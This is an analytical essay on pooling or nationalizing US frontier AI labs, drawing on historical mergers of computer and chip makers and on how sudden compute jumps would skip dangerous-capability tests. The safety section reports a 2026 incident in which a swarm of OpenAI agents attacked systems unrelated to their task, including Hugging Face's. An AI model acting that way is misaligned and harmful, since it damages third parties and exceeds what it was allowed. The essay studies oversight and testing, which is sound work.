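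These departures came three years after the merger, so the merger can't be the main cause. But staff in London still complained that power was moving to California, which suggests that a merged lab can keep its old divisions for years. Google recovered somewhat in the autumn. Mills reports that Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several tests, and in October Google announced another model, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) called its strongest in *Gemini 4 Carbon*.

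Merging rival frontier labs would be harder than merging Brain and DeepMind. Those two had the same owner and used the same make of chip, and their staff already held Google shares.

### Staff power at OpenAI and departures from xAI

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how quickly a lab's workforce can threaten to leave together. The board fired Sam Altman on a Friday. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's employees, and more than 700 of about 770 soon signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Altman returned within five days. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

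The threat worked because Microsoft could offer the whole team pay and compute. If the state merged all five labs, researchers would have fewer places to go. They could start new companies, as Dean did, move abroad, or retire on their shares. Fewer might leave than in Kim's study, but a larger share of those who left might stop doing frontier research.

When SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, five of Musk's 11 cofounders there had already left. Fortune (2026) reported that two more left in February and two in March, along with about a dozen senior engineers. The last two had left by March 28, according to The Next Web (2026), so all six remaining cofounders left within eight weeks of the merger.

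Musk wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Fortune reported that departures had stalled the company's biggest AI project. But the merger may not have caused the departures, since at least one cofounder reportedly left amid tension over demands for better models. Even after these losses, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked an xAI model above the best model Google had released as of August, as Nolan reports.

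### What state employment would change

Pay is the obvious obstacle to keeping researchers. The main federal salary scale stops a little under $200,000 a year, while Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A contractor could pay more than the federal scale, as the companies and universities that run the national laboratories do. But under many contracts the government limits how much of an employee's pay it will reimburse, and it would probably need to make exceptions for top researchers.

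Shares create another problem, because labs use them to keep people. An employee typically earns shares over about four years and loses any they haven't yet earned if they leave early. If the government canceled unearned shares, it would remove a strong reason to stay. If it paid for all of them at once, many researchers would be rich enough to leave immediately. It could instead pay people in installments for as long as they stayed, which would cost a lot but resemble what the labs already do.

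Security clearances could take longer to arrange than pay. Investigations for top-secret clearance have recently taken around eight months on average. The government normally grants clearances only to citizens, and many leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The sample covers people who published at one conference, and some have since become citizens, so it doesn't show how many lab employees would be ineligible.

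A government can relax these rules when it wants someone badly enough. Enrico Fermi led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, but did not become a US citizen until 1944. But a government would find it hard to make exceptions for Chinese researchers in a project whose main purpose was to keep secrets from China.

Some staff would object to the work itself. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees signed a protest letter, that London staff began trying to form a union, and that the safety researcher Alex Turner resigned over the deal. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees said publicly that they resigned because of the deal.

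The signers were well under 1 percent of Google's workforce, and most apparently stayed. But they were objecting to military use of a finished model, and more might leave if the government became their employer. Anthropic's staff may be especially reluctant to join, because some presumably chose a company that refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. No one seems to have published a survey on whether lab employees would join a merged government program.

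### Keeping people where they are

Urgency can overcome many of these objections. Scientists accepted modest pay, strict secrecy and isolation in the desert to work at Los Alamos during the Second World War because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Even then, when the army planned to make them officers, the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and the University of California ran the laboratory with civilian staff. Researchers would probably show similar commitment to a state AI program in a war, but less in a commercial race that many of them already think is moving too fast.

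The government could also sign contracts with the labs and leave researchers with their current employers. Staff would keep their shares and managers, and only those who handled classified work would need clearances. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024) supports this approach. It found that departure rates for acquired employees were closer to those of ordinary hires when the startup's founders stayed and when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit.

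But separate units share less. In the drug study, the inventors who kept up their output were those who worked with the buyer's staff. A program that left each lab alone might keep its researchers but lose much of the benefit of combining methods. That loss matters less if the aim is only one very large run, because a lead lab with its own experienced team needs its rivals' chips much more than their researchers.

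### Why a larger organization makes decisions more slowly

Fred Brooks, who managed software development at IBM, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why adding people to a late project can delay it further. New people need training, and if everyone must coordinate with everyone else, the number of links among n people or teams is:

links = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose each of five labs has four teams working on its next model. If every pair of teams within a lab might need to coordinate, each lab has 6 links, for a total of 30. A merged program with all 20 teams has 190. Managers can avoid most of these links by giving teams separate jobs, but they have to decide on the jobs first, and each lab would bring a team that expected to do the pretraining.

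A single chain of approval can also become a bottleneck. If each lab's leaders can properly assess two major research proposals a month, five labs can assess ten. A merged leadership working at the same rate can assess only two unless it delegates. This would do more harm to a program testing many ideas than to one already committed to a giant run, which needs only one approval.

Merging Brain and DeepMind partly simplified decisions at Google, because the two had been competing for the company's chips. Rival labs each control their own compute and have no such dispute, so a merger would create the kind of bargaining that Google was trying to end.

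### How many months a merger might cost

Google's first Gemini took about eight months from the announcement of the merger. If the training run took three or four of those, other work took the remaining four or five. Adding perhaps two months of coordination before the announcement gives six or seven months for merging two labs with one owner. A year after the merger, Google was still bringing model-building teams together, so 12 months is a reasonable upper estimate for a merger of rivals that goes fairly well.

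| Arrangement | Likely organizational delay before a large run | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that gives one lead lab its rivals' chips | 1–3 months | Judgment, since the lab keeps its staff and plans |
| Full merger under private employment terms | 6–12 months | Google's merger |
| Nationalization with clearances for most staff | 9–18 months | Google's merger and typical clearance times |

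The ranges are rough and exclude the time needed to pass laws or fight lawsuits. The program could link data centers and adapt code at the same time, so the total delay would be closer to the longer of the two than to their sum.

Pooling compute at the end of 2026 would bring a larger run forward by seven or eight months if training compute otherwise grew four- or fivefold a year. The delays from a full merger would probably cancel most or all of that gain, and nationalization with clearances would probably make the run later than it would be without pooling. Under the contract, the run would still come four to seven months sooner, provided the lead lab could start using its rivals' chips soon enough.

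## What happened when governments merged rival computer and chip makers

Since the 1960s, several governments have combined rival computer or chip makers, usually to catch up with a foreign leader. Most wanted sales and independence from American suppliers rather than a single large technical result, such as a record training run. These mergers are therefore better evidence of how long merging takes and what goes wrong than of how large a training run a merged AI program could do.

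### Britain's single computer company

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Britain's computer makers had good engineers, but none was large enough to fund a similar family easily. In 1968 Harold Wilson's government used the new Industrial Expansion Act to push International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) and English Electric Computers to merge into International Computers Limited (ICL). *A Brief History of ICL* says the company was to be "a single national computer company" able to compete internationally.

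The government put in about £17 million, mostly as research grants, and took a small stake. According to the Science Museum Group's *International Computers Limited*, the government held 10.5 percent, ICT's former shareholders held 53.5 percent, and English Electric and the electronics company Plessey held 18 percent each.

ICL combined the two companies' managers, factories and sales staff, but their main products, ICT's 1900 series and English Electric's System 4, were incompatible, and customers had spent years writing programs for one or the other. ICL kept selling both while it designed a replacement, the 2900 series, which it announced in October 1974, six years after the merger. ICL also had too many staff. In a 1983 magazine article, *ICL*, the former salesman Michael Ludlam recalled that there were "more people than jobs", but that the company could afford it because it had little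 competition at the time.

ICL remained Britain's leading computer maker through the 1970s, with help from government orders. In 1979 IBM brought out much cheaper mid-sized computers, and by 1981 ICL needed the government to guarantee £200 million of loans. Its workforce fell from 33,000 in 1980 to 20,000 in 1985. ICL came to depend on the Japanese company Fujitsu for chips, and Fujitsu bought 80 percent of it in 1990, according to Archives of IT.

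Historians disagree about what went wrong at ICL. Martin Campbell-Kelly's 1989 history of the company emphasizes IBM's prices, the recession and the strong pound. Mar Hicks argues in *Programmed Inequality* (2017) that the government pushed ICL toward large, centralized machines just before customers began to want smaller ones. If Hicks is right, state direction did more harm than the merger.

### France's national champion and its European partners

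France had two reasons to want its own computer industry. In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Machines Bull, the leading French maker, and in the mid-1960s the United States refused to let France's atomic energy agency buy powerful American computers for its work on the hydrogen bomb. President de Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul in July 1966. The plan merged two smaller French makers into the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), but left Bull out of the merger and under American ownership.

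CII could start selling computers quickly because it built an American design under license. Its most powerful model, the Iris 80, followed about four years after the merger and was roughly as capable as IBM's larger System/360 machines. But CII sold only about a hundred Iris 80s, many to public bodies.

In 1973 CII joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a venture called Unidata. The partners agreed on a common design, compatible with IBM's, and each took responsibility for different sizes of machine. This was a sensible way to avoid ICL's problem with incompatible products. But in May 1975 the French government chose to merge CII with Bull, by then controlled by another American company, Honeywell, and Unidata collapsed.

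Unidata's defenders think France abandoned a workable European company just as its first machines were reaching customers. Others doubt it could have survived, since CII depended on state money. CGE, one of CII's main shareholders, also competed with Siemens in other markets and disliked the partnership. The new French company didn't become a lasting success either. The state nationalized it in 1982 and had to cover its heavy losses in the early 1990s.

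### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

Soviet ministries had developed many computers that couldn't share programs or equipment such as printers and disk drives. At the end of the 1960s the government decided to standardize on copies of IBM's System/360 so that Soviet users could run the large body of software already written for it. Its Eastern European allies joined the project, and different countries built different models. The Soviet Union picked one design, as a merged AI program would have to do, but it didn't merge companies because the state already owned them all.

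Some of the best Soviet computer scientists objected. They wanted to develop a domestic design or work with ICL, which would have shared its knowledge openly. Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, which went into production in 1968, could do about a million operations per second and was good enough to stay in production for 19 years.

The first copies of IBM's System/360 appeared in 1972, about four years after the decision to copy it and two years after IBM had announced its successor. Soviet and East European factories eventually built more than 15,000 such machines, compared with 355 BESM-6s. Critics such as Boris Malinovsky, a computer designer who wrote a history of Soviet computing, believed that copying had condemned the country to stay behind. Defenders reply that the country was already behind in chips and disk drives, which a better computer design wouldn't have fixed. Both could be right, because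 standardizing helped the Soviet bloc make many more computers but did little to make them more advanced.

### Japan's paired computer makers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also wanted a single national company and proposed one in 1960, partly because the finance ministry didn't want to subsidize several firms (Shimamoto, 2021, *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*). The manufacturers refused to give up control of production and sales, so MITI settled for cooperation on particular tasks.

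In 1961 seven Japanese manufacturers set up a company to buy their computers and rent them to customers, because few could afford to wait years for rental income as IBM did. But when a customer returned a computer, its maker had to buy it back at its remaining book value, so makers still lost money on machines that customers didn't like.

In 1971, facing IBM's new System/370 and American pressure to open the Japanese market, MITI put the six remaining makers into three pairs: Fujitsu with Hitachi, NEC with Toshiba, and Mitsubishi Electric with Oki. Shimamoto writes that each pair received about ¥57 billion for new models by 1976, while IPSJ Computer Museum's *Three Groups of Japanese Manufacturers* appears to give this as the total for all three. The figure is more likely the total, because Shimamoto also reports a budget of ¥34.1 billion for the first three years, a rate that gives about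 ¥57 billion over five.

All three pairs had new computers from 1974, three years after they formed, but the firms hardly merged their work. Fujitsu and Hitachi each announced their own models in the M Series they shared. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) found that even partners were often in conflict and that the six firms "remained largely independent".

Japanese makers had already won their home market before the pairs formed, so the pairs can't explain that success. Foreign computers made up 79 percent of deliveries by value in 1961, but Japanese computers had outsold them since 1968. The pairs may have helped the firms keep their lead when Japan fully opened the market in April 1976.

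In *Computers, Inc*, Anchordoguy (1989) credits protection from imports, financial aid, joint research and the rental company. Shimamoto emphasizes the competition that survived MITI's plans more, and contrasts computers with airliners, where MITI did get its single company. That company designed and sold the YS-11 passenger plane, and paid six manufacturers their costs plus a profit to build the parts, so the manufacturers had little reason to cut costs or find out what airlines wanted. By early 1970 the company had lost ¥8.6 billion, more than its capital, and it lost another ¥14.5 billion the following year.

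### Shared chip research between competitors

In 1975 Japanese politicians heard that IBM was planning computers based on very large scale integration (VLSI), which would put far more circuits on each chip. The ruling party wanted a unified response. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba ran a joint research project while still competing in chips and computers.

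It cost about ¥70 billion, or $288 million. Sakakibara and METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, put the government's share at around 40 percent, but the National Academies put it at 60 percent. The companies had to repay the government's money if the technology made a profit.

The project's best-known part was a laboratory where about 100 researchers from the five companies and a government institute worked together. The companies argued for half a year about where to put it, and choosing research topics took about a year, including talks before the project began. They eventually limited the laboratory to basic problems they all faced, such as drawing finer patterns on silicon. The companies did the work closer to products themselves, and the National Academies note that most of the research took place in the companies' own laboratories.

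Yasuo Tarui, the government engineer who ran the joint laboratory, chose the researchers himself and asked the companies to lend them. He mixed people from different companies in each team. The companies still evaluated their own employees, which reassured the researchers that they had careers to return to. Masato Nebashi, the retired official who managed the project, spent many evenings drinking with the researchers so that they would talk to each other and bring him their complaints.

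The project finished in March 1980, on schedule. Its researchers had built three kinds of machine that draw circuits with electron beams, and it had applied for more than 1,000 patents. Researchers from different companies were joint inventors on 16 percent of these. Tarui thought Japan had caught up with IBM in chip technology and passed it in electron-beam technology, though he was not a neutral judge. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment fell from 70 or 80 percent to about 50 percent by 1980.

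Japanese firms then took over the world market for DRAM, the chips that computers use as working memory. The Shashi's *Elpida Memory*, a company history, puts their share at nearly 90 percent in the 1980s. The firms' heavy investment in factories also contributed, and its effect is hard to separate from the project's. American chipmakers called the project unfair competition, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* describes the trade dispute that followed.

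The funding wasn't exceptional by American standards. The head of Texas Instruments said his company could spend as much alone, and it did. Sakakibara thinks the joint laboratory and clear deadline mattered more, as did the timing, because researchers already had many promising ideas to test.

### Two mergers of memory chip makers

South Korea's government forced a full merger after the 1997 financial crisis. It wanted indebted conglomerates to give up overlapping businesses, so it told Hyundai and LG to combine their memory chip operations. A consulting firm judged Hyundai the better manager. LG rejected the finding but relented in January 1999, after its banks threatened to cut off credit. Hyundai paid about 2.6 trillion won for LG Semicon and completed the merger that October. Samsung, the country's largest chipmaker, stayed separate.

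The merger made Hyundai one of the world's largest memory makers but left it with very large debts. When DRAM prices collapsed in 2001, the company, by then renamed Hynix, survived only because its creditors rescued it. Some economists blame the forced purchase for the debt, while others think the fall in prices would have endangered the two companies anyway. SK, another conglomerate, took control in 2012, and in early 2025 SK Hynix led the world DRAM market with a 36 percent share, ahead of Samsung. But that was 26 years after the merger, and much of the success came from a type of memory for AI chips that didn't exist in 1999.

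In Japan, NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses in December 1999 without a government order. The new company, Elpida, had good technology. Hitachi said in 2001 that Elpida's 450 engineers had developed the first 256-megabit DRAM made with a new, finer process. But Elpida began selling chips only in early 2001, about 14 months after it formed, and had to rely on its parents' factories. Its founders alternated senior posts between NEC and Hitachi managers, which slowed decisions.

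NEC and Hitachi together brought about 15 percent of the world market to the merger, and by early 2003 Elpida had lost more than half of that. The Shashi gives Elpida's share as about 4 percent for 2002, while figures in the Dutch magazine Computable imply around 8 percent. If the two parents were of similar size before the merger, Elpida then had no more of the market than either had held alone.

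Elpida recovered under an outsider, Yukio Sakamoto, who became president in November 2002. He moved borrowed staff onto Elpida's payroll, stopped alternating posts and raised ¥170 billion from new investors. In 2009 Elpida had 17.4 percent of the market, compared with Samsung's 33.6 percent, according to *Elpida to buy Powerchip's DRAM operations* (2011).

The Japanese state stepped in only that year, after another price collapse. A government bank bought ¥30 billion of Elpida's shares because officials didn't want Korea to become the only source of DRAM. Elpida still filed for bankruptcy in February 2012, with debts of ¥448 billion, and the American company Micron bought it in 2013.

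*Elpida Bankruptcy Gives Korea DRAM Dominance* attributes Elpida's bankruptcy to Korean competition in price and technology. Sakamoto, Elpida's president, blamed state funding because he thought a commercial bank would have taken responsibility for rescuing the company if the government bank hadn't become its main lender. The yen was also very strong in 2012. After it weakened and chip prices recovered, the same business earned ¥39 billion in the first quarter after the sale.

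### Whether sharing research worked better than merging

| Case | What was combined | What stayed separate | Time to first major result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's ICL, 1968 | Two computer makers | Their product lines, at first | 6 years to a common range | Rescue in 1981, sale to Fujitsu in 1990 |
| France's CII, 1966 | Two smaller makers | Bull | About 4 years to its top model | Merger with Honeywell-Bull in 1976 |
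| Soviet copies of IBM, late 1960s | Computer designs | Factories, and some Soviet designs | About 4 years | Many more machines, still behind IBM |
| Japan's three pairs, 1971 | Some development work | Companies and production | 3 years | Japanese makers kept their home market |
| Japan's VLSI project, 1976 | Basic research | Companies and products | 4 years | Japanese firms led the world in DRAM |
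| LG Semicon and Hyundai, 1999 | Two memory makers | Samsung | 9 months to complete the merger | Near collapse in 2001, market leader by 2025 |
| Elpida, 1999 | Two memory businesses | The parents' other businesses | 14 months to first sales | Bankruptcy in 2012 |

Firms that kept competing did better within ten years than firms that fully merged. But all the cooperative cases are Japanese, and Japan's firms had other advantages. They were large and had income from other products, and for years the government kept out many foreign computers.

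Cooperation also failed in Japan when the task was less suitable. In 1966 MITI had Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC set up a joint software company with a subsidy of ¥2 billion. The company closed in 1972. Most of MITI's joint software projects in this period failed, because of poor planning and disagreement about their purpose.

Later chip projects disappointed too. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, explains that the VLSI researchers could concentrate on equipment for drawing fine patterns without worrying much about other steps in making a chip. But by the 2000s the steps depended closely on one another. Of two publicly supported projects, MIRAI and Selete, one was supposed to choose a new material and the other to design transistors that used it. Neither could do its part without the other's, so they did almost the same research. They worked in the same building but learned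 of each other's results mainly at public seminars.

For a giant training run, several labs could develop better links between data centers, or ways to keep the run going when chips fail, much as the VLSI companies developed equipment. But one team would probably have to control the model's design, data and training settings, because they affect one another.

The VLSI project is also a poor model for getting a larger run sooner, because the Japanese companies shared research but refused to share their factories. AI labs that followed it would share research without pooling their chips, so their largest runs would grow only if the research led them to use more of their own chips or to train across more sites.

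### Whether incompatible products used up the gain

ICL's six years are a worrying precedent for a merger of AI labs that might bring a training run forward by less than a year, but the merger that formed ICL can't account for all of that time. ICL spent most of it developing a new family of computers that could replace two old ones without making customers rewrite their programs. ICT and English Electric would each have needed new computers in the 1970s anyway.

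AI labs have less of this problem because their customers mostly send text to a model and get text back, and many could switch to a different model in days or weeks. A merged program could therefore stop developing four of the five labs' models much sooner than ICL could stop supporting System 4. It would still have to deal with the labs' different chips and code.

Elpida is a better guide to the delay, since memory chips from different makers are largely interchangeable and customers had no programs to rewrite. Even so, Elpida took 14 months to start selling and about three years to get a president who could make decisions without balancing two parent companies. A slump in DRAM prices caused some of the trouble, but Elpida's recovery after Sakamoto stopped alternating posts between the parents suggests that shared control contributed too. Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind, where one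 owner could settle arguments, produced a competitive model in eight months.

Choosing one design and dropping most others, as the Soviets did, avoids long negotiations. This approach would suit a program meant to produce a very large run quickly, provided the chosen lab's methods were good. Soviet planners could be fairly sure of their choice because IBM had already sold thousands of System/360s, but the planners of a merged AI program would have to choose among labs whose models are nearly equal.

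### Whether weak firms are a guide to leading ones

Most of these governments acted because their companies were already losing. ICL and CII were far smaller than IBM, and NEC and Hitachi combined their memory businesses after Samsung had overtaken them. These firms might have failed sooner without a merger, so their later troubles don't show that merging was a mistake. The five AI labs are leaders and are growing fast, so a merger could disrupt much more.

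Companies that are behind also have an easier research task, because they can see what the leader has done. Samuels (1987), in *Research Collaboration in Japan*, sets out the theory that cooperation among such companies mainly spreads existing knowledge, and quotes a VLSI project participant who said "The weakest gained the most". If the same is true of AI, the lab best at training large models would learn the least from a merger, although the program would probably use its methods. Samuels also says leaders have reason to cooperate when the next advance may be too large for any of them to make alone. That fits a giant training run better, but only if the run is too large for a single lab, and OpenAI's own chips could already have handled one far larger than Grok 4's.

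Hyundai and LG come closest to a merger of leaders, since both were among the world's larger memory makers. Their merger was quick and created a company that eventually led the market, but the company needed a rescue within two years because it had borrowed so much before prices fell. AI companies also have large debts and long-term commitments, so merging them just before a downturn could have a similar result.

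Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of merging from those of money, trade protection and luck, and because these are the famous ones, they may not be typical. Only the VLSI project had both a technical goal and a fixed end date, as a program to train one very large model would. It met its deadline despite a half-year dispute among the companies over a building.

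## Whether pooled compute would bring sudden jumps and less warning

A merged program that got past these delays would train a much larger model than any before it, with little experience of models close to that size. When labs scale up gradually, each model gives them some evidence about how the next will behave. A program that multiplied its compute all at once could skip the scale at which a dangerous ability would first have appeared in a weak form.

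An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how useful that stage can be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face's. The attacks did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic. In response, OpenAI paused some of its research and tightened security. If it had gone straight to a much stronger model, its first incident of this kind might have been far worse.

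### How many tests a jump would skip

In its first scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous abilities every time effective compute rose fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. The number of these checkpoints that a jump passes is the whole-number part of:

ln(increase in effective compute) ÷ ln(test interval)

For a tenfold jump this is 2.30 ÷ 1.39, or about 1.7. The program passes the checkpoint at fourfold and gets about two thirds of the way, on a log scale, to the one at 16-fold. The table also uses the early intervals of OpenAI (twofold) and Google DeepMind (sixfold) and, except where noted, assumes that methods stay the same.

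| Jump | Checkpoints passed at 2-fold intervals | At 4-fold | At 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (pooling the five labs) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6-fold (pooling, plus a 1.7-fold gain from shared methods) | 2 | 1 | Almost 1 |
| 10-fold | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 60-fold (the whole pooled fleet, compared with Grok 4's run) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 500-fold (Berg and Ho's national project, compared with Grok 3's run) | 8 | 4 | 3 |

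Pooling the five labs' chips wouldn't be enough to reach Anthropic's first checkpoint. The bigger jumps require the program to put far more of its chips into one run or buy many more chips. A private lab could do either to some extent. GPT-4 used nearly 70 times the training compute of GPT-3, although OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in between.

Anthropic's policy also included a safety buffer, with tests meant to give a warning while a model was still about a factor of six in effective compute below the level of real concern. Suppose the last model fell just short of triggering the warning. Testing the next model at four times the last one's effective compute would catch the problem with some margin left. If the program instead trained a model with ten times the effective compute and tested it only at the end, the model would already be at about 1.7 times the level of concern.

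Tests during the run would help, but testers would have little time. In a 100-day run with ten times the compute, the new model would match the old one's compute on day 10, reach fourfold on day 40 and sixfold on day 60. Testers would have the 20 days between fourfold and sixfold to finish their work or stop the run. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, in line with recent trends, the same increase would take about eight weeks. Tests on a partly trained model are also less reliable. Anthropic warned that such a model hasn't yet had all its fine-tuning and that its abilities may not grow in proportion to compute during the run.

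### What the labs' policies require now

Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold rule. It first loosened its policy in October 2024 by extending the time between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left staff too little time to improve their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because it judged the science of testing too immature to determine how big a buffer should be.

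Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets reporting deadlines that do not depend on compute. The company must report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. If it uses such a model only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research.

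On recent trends, effective compute grows about 3.9-fold in six months, the longest gap between reports. That is close to the old fourfold interval. If pooling added a 3.5-fold jump, effective compute could grow nearly 14-fold between two reports. The extra analysis for a much more capable model should cover such a jump, but only if staff recognize how capable the model is.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires tests before a model's release and says that risk assessment may also take place during development. OpenAI can treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold if it can't rule that out. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to require evidence of safe behavior throughout training, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also said it would revise its main safety policy.

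Neither company's policy would automatically apply to a state program. The government could adopt the stricter parts of both, or exempt the program from testing, citing urgency.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Skipped tests are less worrying if developers can predict what a larger model will do. Researchers have argued about whether they can since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described dozens of "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones had. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on some arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP to do the same, so the threshold differed between developers.

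Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the scores rose smoothly.

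A task with ten steps shows how this happens. If every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the chance of completing one step, raised to the tenth power:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

In a cyberattack, for example, an attacker who gets through nine of ten defenses may still achieve nothing, so steady improvement on the separate steps could take a model from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. Testers could see this coming by measuring each step separately, which wouldn't work if the ability appeared without earlier progress on the steps.

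Later research supports parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tests models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. That year, Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on particular tasks and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do those tasks without fine-tuning. In some cases they could tell whether an ability would appear in a model trained with up to four times as much compute, which is well short of a tenfold jump.

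OpenAI has made some accurate predictions across much larger gaps in compute. Before it finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth. It was less successful at predicting other abilities. On one test of judging decisions fairly in hindsight, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well.

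Broad measures of capability therefore seem to rise fairly smoothly with compute, but particular abilities can still surprise developers. Grok 4 showed that a larger run doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

Even smooth progress can cross a danger threshold between tests. Suppose a model can do tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and a dangerous task takes 40. By the power law that Whitfill and colleagues fitted, a model with four times the training compute could do 30-hour tasks, and one with ten times could do 45-hour tasks. Testing the model with four times the compute would give a useful warning. But if the power law were reliable, researchers could also predict the larger model's abilities before they started training it. Training an intermediate model is most valuable when abilities grow smoothly enough for it to show some warning signs, but not predictably enough for researchers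 to forecast the larger model's abilities without it.

Labs can also cross capability thresholds without pooling compute. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the "High" level for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, the company could not rule out the next level, "Critical." A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. OpenAI was scaling up in the ordinary way and still had to change its plans within days, though the ability itself may not have jumped, since a small improvement can be enough to cross a threshold.

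### What outsiders would see

New data centers are hard to hide because they need large buildings, cooling equipment and power connections that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI uses such images to estimate when sites will open and how many chips they can hold. If a government reassigned chips in existing data centers, the buildings would look the same. The chips would probably use a lot of power before and after, although a utility might notice steadier demand if a site switched from serving customers to training.

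A very large reassignment would leave other traces. If the program took half the labs' chips, users would notice slower service, and listed companies would have to explain lost revenue to investors. A program that took a tenth of the chips might avoid both effects, but it would also gain much less compute.

Secrecy can attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If the best-known AI researchers stopped publishing and their labs released no new models, China would probably guess that they were working on a secret program. But it would have little idea how advanced the program was, and might assume the worst.

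People in the United States would lose some warning too. Testers can now compare the models that rival labs release, and one lab's discovery of a dangerous ability can alert the others. When OpenAI announced its findings about Astra, every competitor learned that such abilities might be close. Forethought adds that a single project would leave fewer people outside it with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Labs already keep their strongest models private for a time and redact their risk reports, but a secret national program would probably disclose even less. A merged program could avoid much of this loss of warning by publishing its test results.

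### Whether one program could be more careful

A merged program doesn't have to use all its compute at once. It would probably need trial runs before a record run, and its safety staff could test the resulting models. Before a tenfold jump, for example, it could train a model with four times the compute of the previous largest run. If the tenfold run takes 100 days, the fourfold run would take 40 on the same chips. With three weeks of tests, this would delay the larger run by about two months, a small part of the 17 to 20 months that a tenfold jump saves.

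OpenAI made a choice of this kind in August 2026, when it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and did smaller runs first to check how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Precautions can take compute as well as time: OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitored. A program with more chips could spare that compute more easily.

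A pooled program would also be under less pressure from domestic rivals. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this delay "very substantial" because American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart." A program that included those labs could wait six weeks without losing customers or researchers to them.

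The government could inspect one program more easily than five. Its inspectors would need to learn only one set of systems, and no company could keep information from them as a trade secret. But the government would be checking its own work. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of criticism that it put promotion first. An independent inspector who reported to Congress could reduce this problem. However, Forethought warns that such checks depend on policy, and a government can drop them more easily than it can recreate competing labs.

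### Using a lead to pause

A bigger lead over China could give the United States time to pause, and Anthropic's policy already links caution to a lead. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model capable of automating AI research, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. With the other American labs inside the same program, only competition from foreign developers would prevent such a delay.

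But the lead from pooling is probably too short for the pause that many people want. At the end of 2025, merging the five labs' compute would have been worth three to six months of progress in capability. Amodei argues that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The lead from pooling would be larger if the merger came just as AI began to automate research.

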